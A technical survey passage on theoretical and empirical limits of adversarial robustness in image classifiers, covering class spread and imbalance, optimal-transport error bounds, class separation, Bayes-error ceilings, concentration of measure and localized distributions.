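Real classes can differ in spread. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studies Gaussian classes, one with a larger standard deviation than the other, and proves that the most robust linear classifier makes more errors on the wider class than the best ordinary linear classifier does.

A one-dimensional example shows why. A narrow class is centred at −3 with standard deviation 1, a wide class is centred at 3 with standard deviation 2, and the attacker can move points by up to 1. The boundary that minimises the average clean error is at −0.78, nearer to the narrow class because its points vary less. The attacker can move both classes towards the middle by 1, so the most robust boundary is the one that minimises the clean error for classes centred at −2 and 2. It is at −0.34, closer to the wide class than the first boundary.

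| | Best boundary for clean inputs | Most robust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error, narrow class | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Clean error, wide class | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Robust error, narrow class | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Robust error, wide class | 8.3% | 12.1% |

Moving the boundary lowers the average robust error from 9.6% to 8.5%, but the narrow class gets all of the benefit.

Xu and his co-authors found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class. They trained one 18-layer residual network normally and another with PGD, then attacked both at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

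| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

(The paper's text gives slightly lower figures for cats, 32.8% and 82.4%.)

Adversarial training raised the clean error on cats by 23.5 points and on cars by 4.3. The average robust error was 56.4%, but the error on cats was 48 points higher than on cars. About 29 points of that difference come from cats that the network gets wrong before any attack, and about 20 from cats that it labels correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to change the label.

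These figures fit the Gaussian model, but they do not show that unequal spread is the cause, because Xu and colleagues did not measure how much each class of photographs varies. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found gaps between classes across many datasets, networks and training schedules, and attributed them partly to a different cause, the resemblance between some classes. In CIFAR-10, for example, cats look like dogs, while few other classes look like cars. In the model's terms, the cat class may be closer to its nearest neighbour as well as more spread out.

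Giving the weaker classes more weight in training narrowed the gaps in that study but lowered overall accuracy or robustness. *GF-Score* (2026) lists at least six later training methods for narrowing such gaps, including one that adapts the strength of the training attack to each class.

### When one class is rare

Unequal class proportions can have an even stronger effect. In ordinary classification, imbalance makes the average error easier to reduce, because a classifier can favour the common class. Mousavi Hosseini and his co-authors proved that the clean error of the most robust classifier can instead have a local minimum when the classes are balanced and rise to a maximum on either side as the proportions become unequal.

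The result applies to one-dimensional classes centred at −2 and 2 with standard deviation 1, if the budget is more than 1. The table uses a budget of 1.5.

| Share of the common class | Clean error, best ordinary classifier | Clean error, most robust classifier | Its clean error on the rare class | Lowest achievable robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| 70% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 12.5% | 25.3% |
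| 90% | 1.2% | 5.8% | 57.8% | 9.9% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 99.5% | 1.0% |

The attacker can move the class centres to within 0.5 of the midpoint, where the two classes overlap heavily. An input then reveals little about its class, so the best guess depends mostly on which class is more common. When the common class makes up 90% of the data, the most robust classifier has a robust error of 9.9%, hardly better than the 10% it would get by always predicting the common class. It also misclassifies more than half of the rare class without any attack.

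This happens because the classifier minimises an average over all inputs. If the average gave the two classes equal weight, the boundary would return to the middle. The theory assumes that the learner knows the distribution exactly. With real data, a rare class also has fewer training examples, which is a separate disadvantage. The classes in the standard image benchmarks are equally or almost equally common, so robust accuracy on these benchmarks is a poor guide to robust accuracy on a dataset with rare classes.

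### The lowest robust error for any two classes

Few real datasets look Gaussian, but Bhagoji and colleagues used an observation about pairs of inputs to derive the lowest achievable robust error for any two balanced classes.

Suppose that two inputs from different classes lie within 2ε of each other. The attacker can move either of them to the point halfway between. A classifier gives only one answer there, so it must be wrong about at least one of the two. Now pair inputs of one class with inputs of the other, using each input at most once and pairing only inputs that lie within 2ε. If the largest possible pairing covers a share m of each class, then at least one input in every pair is lost, and

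lowest achievable robust error ≥ m/2.

Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier always reaches m/2 exactly. Their proof uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another while minimizing a chosen quantity. Here that quantity is the amount of probability that travels further than 2ε, and its minimum is 1 − m.

In an example with four equally likely points on a line, class A is at 0 and 5, and class B is at −1.5 and 1.5. With a budget of 1, an A point and a B point can form a pair if they are at most 2 apart. The A point at 0 can pair with either B point, but only one at a time, and the A point at 5 is too far from both. So m is 1/2 and the lowest achievable robust error is 25%. A classifier that answers B below 3.25 and A above it achieves this, because it misclassifies only the point at 0. The argument needs a pairing because counting every point that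 has a point of the other class within 2 would give three out of four instead of two.

With a budget of 2, points up to 4 apart can form pairs. The point at 0 then pairs with the one at −1.5, and the point at 5 with the one at 1.5, which raises the lowest achievable robust error to 50%. Below a budget of 0.75, no points can pair and the lowest robust error is zero. The lowest clean error is zero at every budget.

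The formula for Gaussian classes follows from the same argument. If the attacker shifts each class's distribution by ε towards the other, m is the share of the two distributions that then overlaps.

### Applying the bound to images

Bhagoji and his co-authors computed the bound for classes 3 and 7 of three image datasets. In the usual numbering, these are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They took 2,000 training images from each class, computed the distance from every image in one class to every image in the other, and used standard matching software to find the largest pairing. They also trained a network adversarially and attacked it on the same images.

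At ℓ∞ budgets, the classes were so far apart that the lower bound on robust error was not very informative. With an ℓ2 attacker, the networks' robust error exceeded the bound at every budget where the comparison was informative, and the gap widened as the budget grew. Adversarial training failed completely above a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet the bound reaches 50% only at a much larger ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets.

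Adversarial training failed at a smaller perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets, even though these distances suggest that CIFAR-10 should be the easiest of the three to defend. Distances between images therefore cannot explain why CIFAR-10 networks are less robust than MNIST networks. Poor generalisation to new images cannot explain this gap either, because the attacks used training images.

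*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the bound to more than two classes, where considering pairs of inputs is no longer enough. If there are three equally likely inputs from three classes, and the attacker can make any two of them look alike but not all three, a classifier that guesses at random between the two candidates is right half the time. If the attacker can move all three to one common point, no classifier is right more than a third of the time. Dai and her colleagues therefore recorded every group of inputs that the attacker could move to one point, and found the best classifier by linear programming. Considering only small groups gave nearly the exact answer at the attack budgets used in practice. The gap between trained networks and the optimum was much larger with many classes than with two.

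These bounds are on the error rate, whereas most networks learn by minimising cross-entropy, which also penalises low confidence in the right answer. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) derives the corresponding exact bounds for cross-entropy and other convex losses. For a finite dataset, a computer can find them by solving a convex optimisation problem. In small experiments, the new bounds on cross-entropy were tighter than those from earlier results.

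*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) distinguishes a learned classifier's shortfall from the most robust classifier from the error that perturbations cause even for the most robust one. This second error comes from small regions where the more likely label changes. A classifier can give one answer throughout such a region, which misclassifies some clean inputs, or keep a boundary there, which leaves nearby inputs open to attack. When the perturbation budget is well above a certain threshold, the error from perturbations dominates.

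### Measured distances between real classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) uses distances between classes to argue that robustness and accuracy need not conflict on the standard image datasets. A dataset is r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such data, the paper constructs a classifier that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to a budget of r. The classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An input moved by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

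They then measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups a subset of ImageNet into broader categories.

| | ε | 2ε | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
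| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances exceed 2ε, and MNIST's would do so even at its usual budget of ε = 0.3. The SVHN figure excludes three of 73,257 training images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet also contained three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. Yang and colleagues concluded that adversarial training reduces accuracy because current methods generalise poorly, not because of any property of the data.

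Their measurements rule out the explanation that an attacker can turn a training image of a cat into something equally close to a training image of a dog. But the ℓ∞ distance between two images is large whenever a single pixel value differs a lot. A distance of 0.212 means only that any two CIFAR-10 images from different classes differ in some pixel value by at least 54 of the 255 brightness steps. Two photographs of the same cat could easily differ by that much. So a new image may be far from every dog in the training set and just as far from every cat, in which case the constructed classifier has no good basis for choosing between them.

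Measured separation is also a poor guide to training. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) compared it with the size of training perturbation that gave the best overall accuracy. The best size was about twice the size implied by the separation on a two-dimensional dataset, and less than a fifth of it on CIFAR-10. Even when a robust linear boundary exists, it can be harder to learn than an accurate one. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) illustrates this with classes that are only just far enough apart for a robust boundary to exist, so that only one of the many perfectly accurate linear boundaries is also perfectly robust.

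Outside image recognition, classes may not be separate. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) measured 13 other datasets and found that five contained nearly identical inputs with different labels, mostly where the inputs had been converted to binary features. In the worst dataset, 32% of the examples had to be removed to separate the classes.

### A ceiling from overlapping classes

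Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, start from the opposite assumption, that image classes overlap. A small, blurred photograph of an animal from behind might show a cat or a dog, and no classifier can be right about both. They argue that demanding robustness makes this ambiguity worse, and calculate a ceiling on certified accuracy as follows:

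1. Estimate the probability density of each class.
2. Spread each density evenly over all perturbations within the budget, because robustness requires the neighbours of an input to share its label.
3. Find the boundaries where the likeliest class changes in the spread-out distribution.
4. Count all the probability within ε of these boundaries as lost, and add the unavoidable clean error everywhere else.

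For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the ceiling is 67.49%. Zhang and Sun point out that the best published certified accuracy rose only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which is consistent with this ceiling. On Moons, an artificial dataset with a known distribution, a network with certified training reached 84.24%, just below the calculated ceiling of 85.72%.

The CIFAR-10 ceiling is hard to reconcile with later results, though. It applies to changes of up to 2/255, but Bunzel lists a record robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255. A network that withstands every change of up to 8/255 also withstands every smaller one, so its accuracy at 2/255 must be at least as high. AutoAttack gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy, but that estimate would have to be almost eight points too high for the ceiling to hold.

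The calculation itself is also flawed because it counts the same perturbation twice, first when step 2 spreads the classes into each other and again when step 4 discards everything near the boundary. Its upper limit on robust accuracy can therefore be lower than what a classifier actually achieves. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example with ‖μ‖ = 3, σ = 1 and ε = 2, the four steps give an unavoidable robust error of 27.1%, but the classifier with its boundary midway between the classes has a robust error of 15.9%.

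For real images, step 1 is also difficult. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which spreads a small amount of probability around each image and adds the results together. With a few thousand images per class and 3,072 pixel values per image, the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on how widely the probability is spread.

Their reply to the separation argument is stronger. They cite CIFAR-10H, a relabelling of CIFAR-10 images in which people disagreed about more than a third of the images. But an image counts towards that third if even one annotator dissents, and a classifier that gives the majority answer will usually be right. Zhang and Sun themselves estimate the Bayes error for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST at between 3.1% and 5.2%. Ambiguous labels therefore limit robust accuracy, but this evidence puts the limit well above 67.49%.

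### Why distances in a sample do not settle the matter

Yang and colleagues assume that each class occupies its own region and that the gaps between sampled images of different classes are similar to the gaps between those regions. Zhang and Sun assume that the classes have smooth densities that overlap. The same 50,000 photographs are compatible with both assumptions, because any finite set of distinct images has some distance between its classes.

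In many dimensions, the smallest distance between sampled points from opposite classes can be very misleading. The earlier Gaussian classes with ‖μ‖ = 3 and σ = 1 show this when they have 3,072 coordinates, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has values. Random variation in all those coordinates pushes the points apart, so two points from opposite classes are typically about √(2 × 3,072 + 36) ≈ 79 apart, with a standard deviation of only about 1. With 5,000 points from each class, almost certainly none of the 25 million pairs is closer than 70. The lowest achievable robust error is nevertheless 15.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 2 and 50% at a budget of 3, even though the measurement used for the image datasets would suggest that these classes are safe at any budget up to 35.

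A fresh test set would not expose the problem, because its points would be just as far from the training points. The pairing method of Bhagoji and colleagues has the same weakness. Its figure is exact for the 4,000 images used, but on average too low for the distribution they came from, because the best classifier for a sample can fit chance features of that sample. García Trillos and García Trillos note that when the attacker has a fixed budget, the calculation does not constrain a classifier's outputs further than ε from the data, where most new images will lie.

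The example shows that sampled images could be far apart whether or not the CIFAR-10 classes overlap. It doesn't show that the classes do overlap, because photographs are far more structured than Gaussian noise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. Their argument therefore depends on the expectation that close images from different classes are too rare to matter in a test set.

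The way researchers choose budgets is better evidence for a low limit. If people can still recognise the perturbed images, a classifier as good as a person would have a low robust error. This argument does not depend on pixel distances, but it is only as precise as the checks on human judgement, and Jacobsen and colleagues found those checks inadequate for MNIST at a budget of 0.3.

### Label sharpness in medical images

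Distances between classes may still be useful for comparing datasets. In medical images, a small tumour can change the correct label while leaving nearly every pixel the same. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, measured how abruptly labels change with a quantity they call label sharpness:

K = max |yⱼ − yₖ| / ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖,

where the maximum covers all pairs among 1,000 randomly chosen images and the labels are 0 or 1. Pairs with the same label contribute nothing, so K is simply one divided by the smallest ℓ2 distance between images of different classes.

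Seven sets of X-ray, CT and MRI scans typically had a K of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, compared with about 1 × 10⁻⁴ for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet. The closest images with different labels were therefore about 40% as far apart in the medical datasets as in the others. Photographs of skin lesions, which resemble both kinds of image, often had a K between the two values.

Konz and Mazurowski then trained six ordinary networks on between 500 and 1,750 images from each dataset and attacked them with one-step perturbations. The attacks generally increased loss more for networks trained on datasets with sharper labels. At an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, the correlation between label sharpness and this increase was between 0.47 and 0.77, depending on the network. At 8/255, it was between 0.18 and 0.58.

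The pattern agrees with the Gaussian model, in which closer classes are easier to attack, but eleven datasets is a small sample for such a correlation. Medical and natural images also differ in many ways besides label sharpness, and a one-step attack on networks without adversarial training reveals little about the best robustness that either kind of data allows. K depends on a single pair of images, so one duplicate with conflicting labels, like the one in SVHN, would make it infinite. Konz and Mazurowski tried to rule out other causes for the related finding that networks generalise less well on medical images, but could not definitively attribute it to label sharpness.

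## How concentrated the data are and how many pixels they have

In the example with Gaussian classes in 3,072 dimensions, points from opposite classes were typically 79 apart, but a typical point was only 3 from the boundary between the classes. Many high-dimensional distributions behave like this: nearly all points lie close to any set of substantial probability, whatever its shape. This is called concentration of measure. If the set consists of the inputs that a classifier assigns to other classes, an attacker can push nearly every input into it with a small change. Several theorems use this argument to prove that no accurate classifier can be robust on certain distributions. Whether they apply to photographs depends on how photographs are distributed in the space of possible images.

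### Why most of a sphere lies near any half of it

On a globe of radius 1, the northern hemisphere and a strip reaching 0.1 further south cover 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, they cover almost everything. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use this bound for n dimensions:

share of the sphere within ε of a half-sphere ≥ 1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

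The squared coordinates of a point on the unit sphere in n dimensions add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically around 1/√n, or 0.018 for n = 3,072. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so nearly all points are close to the equator. For this n, fewer than one point in seven million is more than ε = 0.1 from it. The poles can be anywhere, so the same is true of any other equator. An isoperimetric inequality extends the result to other shapes. Of all sets that cover half the sphere, a half-sphere has the fewest points within ε of it, so nearly all points are within ε of any such set.

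*Adversarial Spheres* (2018), by Gilmer and colleagues, applied this geometry to the task of classifying points on two concentric spheres, one for each class. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) describes a version in which the radii are 1 and 1.3. A classifier that checks whether an input is more than 1.15 from the centre makes no errors and withstands any change shorter than 0.15.

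If a trained network gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong, the errors are hardest to reach when they form a single round cap. In 3,072 dimensions, even this cap is on average only about 0.042 from a random point, so an attacker can usually reach an error with a change of that size, although the other sphere is 0.3 away. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the distance only to 0.056. Gilmer and his co-authors concluded that, on this dataset, explaining why a network is vulnerable only requires explaining why it makes any errors at all. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows how to build a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data, although standard networks rarely learn one in high dimensions.

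### A theorem about images in a cube

The argument about spheres applies only to classifiers that make some errors. Shafahi and colleagues proved a result that holds even for perfect classifiers. Their inputs lie in the cube of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and they assume that each class has a probability density that never exceeds some number U. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and a class packed into a small part of it has a larger U.

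Take any classifier that assigns at most half of the cube to class c. For a random input from class c, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong or that an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can change its label is at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The published theorem has exp(−2πε²), but its proof gives exp(−πε²).) The proof has four steps:

1. The points that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half of the cube.
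2. By an isoperimetric inequality for the cube, all but a share exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the volume lies within ε of those points.
3. An input from class c is safe only if it lies in the remaining volume.
4. The density is at most U, so the remaining volume holds at most U times that share of the class.

If U = 1 and ε = 1, at least 99.3% of the class is vulnerable. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, but it affects how small the change looks. In a 32 × 32 colour image, spreading a change of ℓ2 length 1 evenly over all 3,072 values alters each by less than five of the 255 brightness steps. In a larger image, the same change alters each value even less.

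### Ten equal classes in a uniform cube

Ding and colleagues worked out the case of ten equally common classes that together fill the cube evenly. They considered a classifier that makes no errors on clean inputs, so it assigns exactly a tenth of the cube to each class. They used a sharper form of the inequality, which says that if a set fills a share p of the cube, where p is at least 1/2, then the share within ε of the set is at least

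Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε√(2π)),

where Φ is the normal probability function from the Gaussian model and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the calculation goes as follows:

1. From the point of view of one class, the other nine fill 90% of the cube, and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.282.
2. The attack adds 0.5 × √(2π) = 1.253, for a total of 2.535.
3. Φ(2.535) = 0.9944, so the safe inputs of this class fill at most 0.56% of the cube.
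4. The safe inputs of all ten classes fill at most 5.6% of the cube.

An attacker therefore succeeds on at least 94% of inputs at the budget usual for CIFAR-10. This result depends on the classifier being accurate, since a classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of only 90%.

Ding and his co-authors did a similar calculation for data spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, and found that an ℓ2 budget of 0.09 leaves at least 97% of inputs vulnerable. They suggest that CIFAR-10 may be harder to defend than MNIST partly because its images are distributed more like a ball than a cube. But the ball is also much smaller than the cube, since its points are at most 1 from the centre and a typical point of the cube is about 16 from the centre. If the ball were enlarged 16 times, the corresponding budget would be 1.44, nearly three times the one used for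 the cube. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that a ball's shape makes classes harder to defend.

Binarized MNIST shows how far real data can be from uniform. Ding and colleagues certified a network on these digits with an error of 3% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The certificate also covers any change with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.3, since such a change fits within the ℓ∞ budget. If the digits had filled the cube evenly, an accurate classifier would have had a robust error of at least 79% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, by the formula above.

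The discrepancy comes from the density. Suppose that a class in 3,072 dimensions is uniform over a box that spans 99% of each pixel's range. Its density is 1/0.99³⁰⁷², or about 25 trillion, and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is below zero until ε reaches about 3. If the box spans half of each range, the bound is positive only when ε exceeds 26, which is almost half the diagonal of the cube. The theorem is correct for these distributions but gives no useful bound for small perturbations.

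The bound is also weak for ℓ∞ attackers, even with uniform data. Shafahi and colleagues found that this weakness is not an artifact of their proof, because some sets gain very little volume when they expand by ε in every coordinate. One such set is the half of the cube where the first coordinate is above 1/2, as in the earlier example with a robust error of 2ε.

### Measuring concentration in MNIST and CIFAR-10

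Researchers can also try to measure concentration directly. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, asked how robust a classifier could be if it had to make at least a certain share of errors, α. They defined

h(α, ε) = the smallest probability of the ε-expansion of E, over all sets E with probability at least α,

where the ε-expansion of E contains every input within ε of E. If E is the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, its ε-expansion contains every input that an attacker can turn into an error. No classifier with a clean error of α can therefore have a robust error below h(α, ε). This argument counts an attack as successful only if the answer is wrong for the perturbed image itself, which makes no difference as long as small changes preserve the true label.

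Nobody can check every possible set, so the researchers searched for sets that expand as little as possible. For ℓ∞ attacks, they grouped the images in the densest regions into clusters, enclosed each cluster in a box, and let E be everything outside the boxes. For ℓ2 attacks, they made E a union of balls. They chose the sets using training images and measured the expansion on test images. The table compares the results with those of networks with similar clean error.

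| | Clean error, network | Robust error, network | Size of the set found | Size after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.20% | 10.70% | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 1.00% | 20.00% | 1.08% | 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.70% | 52.96% | 14.22% | 29.21% |

The network was close to the best the search could find on MNIST with the ℓ∞ attacker, but far from the best in the other two cases. For an ℓ2 attacker on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.49, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set that grew only from 5.14% to 5.83%. They concluded that concentration of measure cannot be the only reason networks are vulnerable.

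Each figure in the last column comes from one particular set, and a better set might expand less, so the true value of h may be lower. The figures are therefore not limits on robustness. The record robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a robust error of 24.72%, which is already below 29.21%. A network with fewer clean errors also faces a lower limit. Apart from sampling error, the search proves that concentration doesn't force the robust error above these values, but not that anyone can train a classifier whose errors fall in the chosen set.

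*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) continued this work with half spaces, the sets of points on one side of a flat boundary. It describes concentration as a limit on the robustness of every model, but this again assumes a minimum clean error α, and concentration imposes no limit if α is zero.

### When a robust classifier can exist

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) was early to point out a gap in the theorem about the cube. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its boundary, but natural images may all lie near the centre. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) developed this objection into a theory. It notes that people recognise perturbed images well, so a general proof that robust classifiers cannot exist must rest on assumptions that natural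 images violate.

Their central idea is that of a localized distribution, which has most of its probability in a region of exponentially small volume. More exactly, there must be a set S that holds at least 1 − δ of the probability and whose volume is at most C · exp(−nε), for some constant C. Pal and his co-authors scale all inputs to fit inside a ball of radius 1, well away from its edge, and consider ℓ2 attacks. They prove that if any classifier has a robust error of at most δ at budget ε, at least one class is localized in this sense:

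1. The overall robust error is an average over classes, so it is at most δ for at least one class, k.
2. Let A be the region where the classifier answers k. An input of class k is safe only if it lies in A and at least ε from the edge of A. This inner part of A must therefore hold at least 1 − δ of the class.
3. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which relates the volumes of two sets to the volume of their sum, the inner part has at most (1 − ε)ⁿ times the volume of A. This is less than exp(−nε) times the volume of A.

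If the K classes are equally common, the argument works for all of them, with Kδ in place of δ.

The requirement that a class occupy an exponentially small volume is easy to meet in high dimensions. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, the inner part of A has less than one 25-trillionth of the volume of A, even though its edge is only 1% of the ball's radius further in. So although a class must be localized to be defended, finding that it is localized is only weak evidence that it can be defended.

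Two classes may be localized in the same small region, so Pal and colleagues also require the classes to be separated. Each class k must have a set Sₖ that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most γ of its probability may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier that assigns k to every point within ε of Sₖ but not within ε of any other class's set then has a robust error of at most δ + γ. As in the argument of Yang and colleagues for separated classes, an attack of size ε cannot change the assigned class for an input in Sₖ that is more than 2ε from all the other sets. The classifier can fail only on inputs outside Sₖ, which make up at most δ of the class, and on those within 2ε of another set, which make up at most γ. This argument depends only on separation and does not use the volume of the sets.

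### A robust classifier on the sphere

Pal and his co-authors give an example on the unit sphere where the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not rule out robustness. Points in the first class lie within 0.1 of a chosen point P, measured along the surface, with every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class grows without limit near P, so U is infinite and the theorem's bound is useless.

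A classifier whose boundary lies at distance 0.1 from P makes no errors on clean data. With a budget of 0.01, an attacker can push the outermost tenth of the first class across the boundary, but almost none of the second class, because nearly all of its points are close to the equator, about 1.57 from P. Each class makes up half of the data, so the robust error is about 5%. It rises to 50% at a budget of 0.1.

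Moving the boundary outwards to a distance of 0.8 from P gives a much lower robust error, below 0.2% in 100 dimensions at a budget of 0.5. This works because concentration of measure puts nearly all of the second class near the equator, which leaves nearly all of the space between the two classes empty. The example is therefore stronger than it appears with the published classifier.

### Two meanings of "concentrated"

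Pal and colleagues call a distribution "concentrated" if most of its probability lies in a tiny volume, and prove that robustness requires this property. Shafahi and colleagues use the word in much the same sense when they write that highly concentrated image classes can be relatively safe. Xiong and colleagues use "high concentration" to mean concentration of measure, and report that datasets with this property are inevitably non-robust, which would contradict Pal and colleagues' result if both terms meant the same thing.

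A distribution can be both localized and concentrated in the sense of concentration of measure. In the task with two spheres, each class lies on a surface with no volume, so it is as localized as possible. Yet nearly all points on either surface are close to any set that covers a substantial part of it. A robust classifier exists, but any classifier with a few errors is vulnerable. Showing that image classes are localized therefore counters the bound of Shafahi and colleagues, which compares each class with the volume of the cube, but it doesn't counter every argument from concentration of measure. As Mahloujifar and colleagues mention, Fawzi and others proved in 2018 that images from a suitably smooth generator with Gaussian random inputs show concentration of measure, however little of the cube they fill.

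### How localized are real image classes?

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated localization in three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of seeds from 15 vegetables.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

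The originals are at least 512 pixels wide, and the researchers shrank them to several sizes. This keeps the subject of each picture the same while the number of pixels changes. For each class, they rotated the coordinate axes to line up with the directions in which its images vary most, and drew the smallest box along these axes that contained every image. They then computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n.

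If λ is positive and does not shrink as n grows, the volume falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is exp(−λ).

| λ | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all classes together | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
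| Food-30, all classes together | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all classes together | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

For the average class of seeds, the typical side shrinks from 0.45 at the lowest resolution to 0.05 at the highest. This makes sense because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. For example, dividing a patch of sky into more pixels adds dimensions but hardly any variation.

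With these values, the theorem about the cube is no longer informative. At λ = 0.80, its bound is negative until the perturbation's mean squared error (the average squared change in pixel value) reaches about 0.25, which corresponds to changing each value by about half its range. For every network in the same study, at least 90% of the attacks that aimed for any wrong answer succeeded with a mean squared error below 0.001.

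In these estimates, the classes are only slightly more localized than the datasets that contain them, especially in ResynthDB, so most of the effect comes from properties that all the pictures share. The estimates are also little evidence of whether the classes are far enough apart for Pal and colleagues' positive result to apply. Malekzadeh Goradel and her co-authors say that checking separation is generally intractable for real images.

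Most of the images used for the estimates are also artificial. A box in n dimensions has zero volume unless it contains more than n images, and a 96 × 96 colour picture has 27,648 values. The researchers therefore flipped, rotated, cropped, filtered and compressed the originals until they had at least 30,000 images per class, which for the seeds meant 100 versions of each of 300 photographs. They describe this as a numerical device, not an attempt to sample the true distribution. It probably exaggerates the trend, because the narrowest sides of the box come out too short when the number of images barely exceeds the number of dimensions. With 30,000 independent Gaussian samples, this would add about 0.4 to λ at 96 × 96 and almost nothing at 32 × 32. Versions of the same few hundred photographs are far from independent, so the true error could be larger. Still, the Gaussian correction is too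 small to explain the rise from 0.80 to 2.91.

### What should happen when images get larger

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked networks at four resolutions, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. Their findings can be compared with predictions from two earlier results.

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that every classifier is vulnerable on the original digits at an ℓ2 budget of ε if and only if every classifier is equally vulnerable on the enlarged digits at a budget of bε. A classifier for the enlarged digits can average each block and apply the original classifier to the averages. A change of ℓ2 length r within a block moves its average by at most r/b, so the attacker needs a change b times as long to have the same effect. The enlarged digits also have b² times as many pixels, so the mean squared error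 that the attacker needs stays the same.

Shafahi and colleagues' experiments agreed with the theorem for adversarially trained networks. Each time the width of the digit images doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels, the ℓ2 perturbation needed for a given attack success rate also doubled. Networks with ordinary training became much easier to fool as the images grew. The training must have caused this, since the best possible classifier was no less robust on larger images. They also compared 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10 images, which have almost the same number of values, and found that CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable. They attributed the difference to the complexity of the photographs rather than the number of pixels.

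*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, studies networks rather than data. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε raises the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradients with respect to the n pixel values. In networks with the usual random starting weights, this sum grows like √n, so larger images should be easier to attack whatever they show. The dependence on n persists after training, although regularization that penalises large gradients weakens it.

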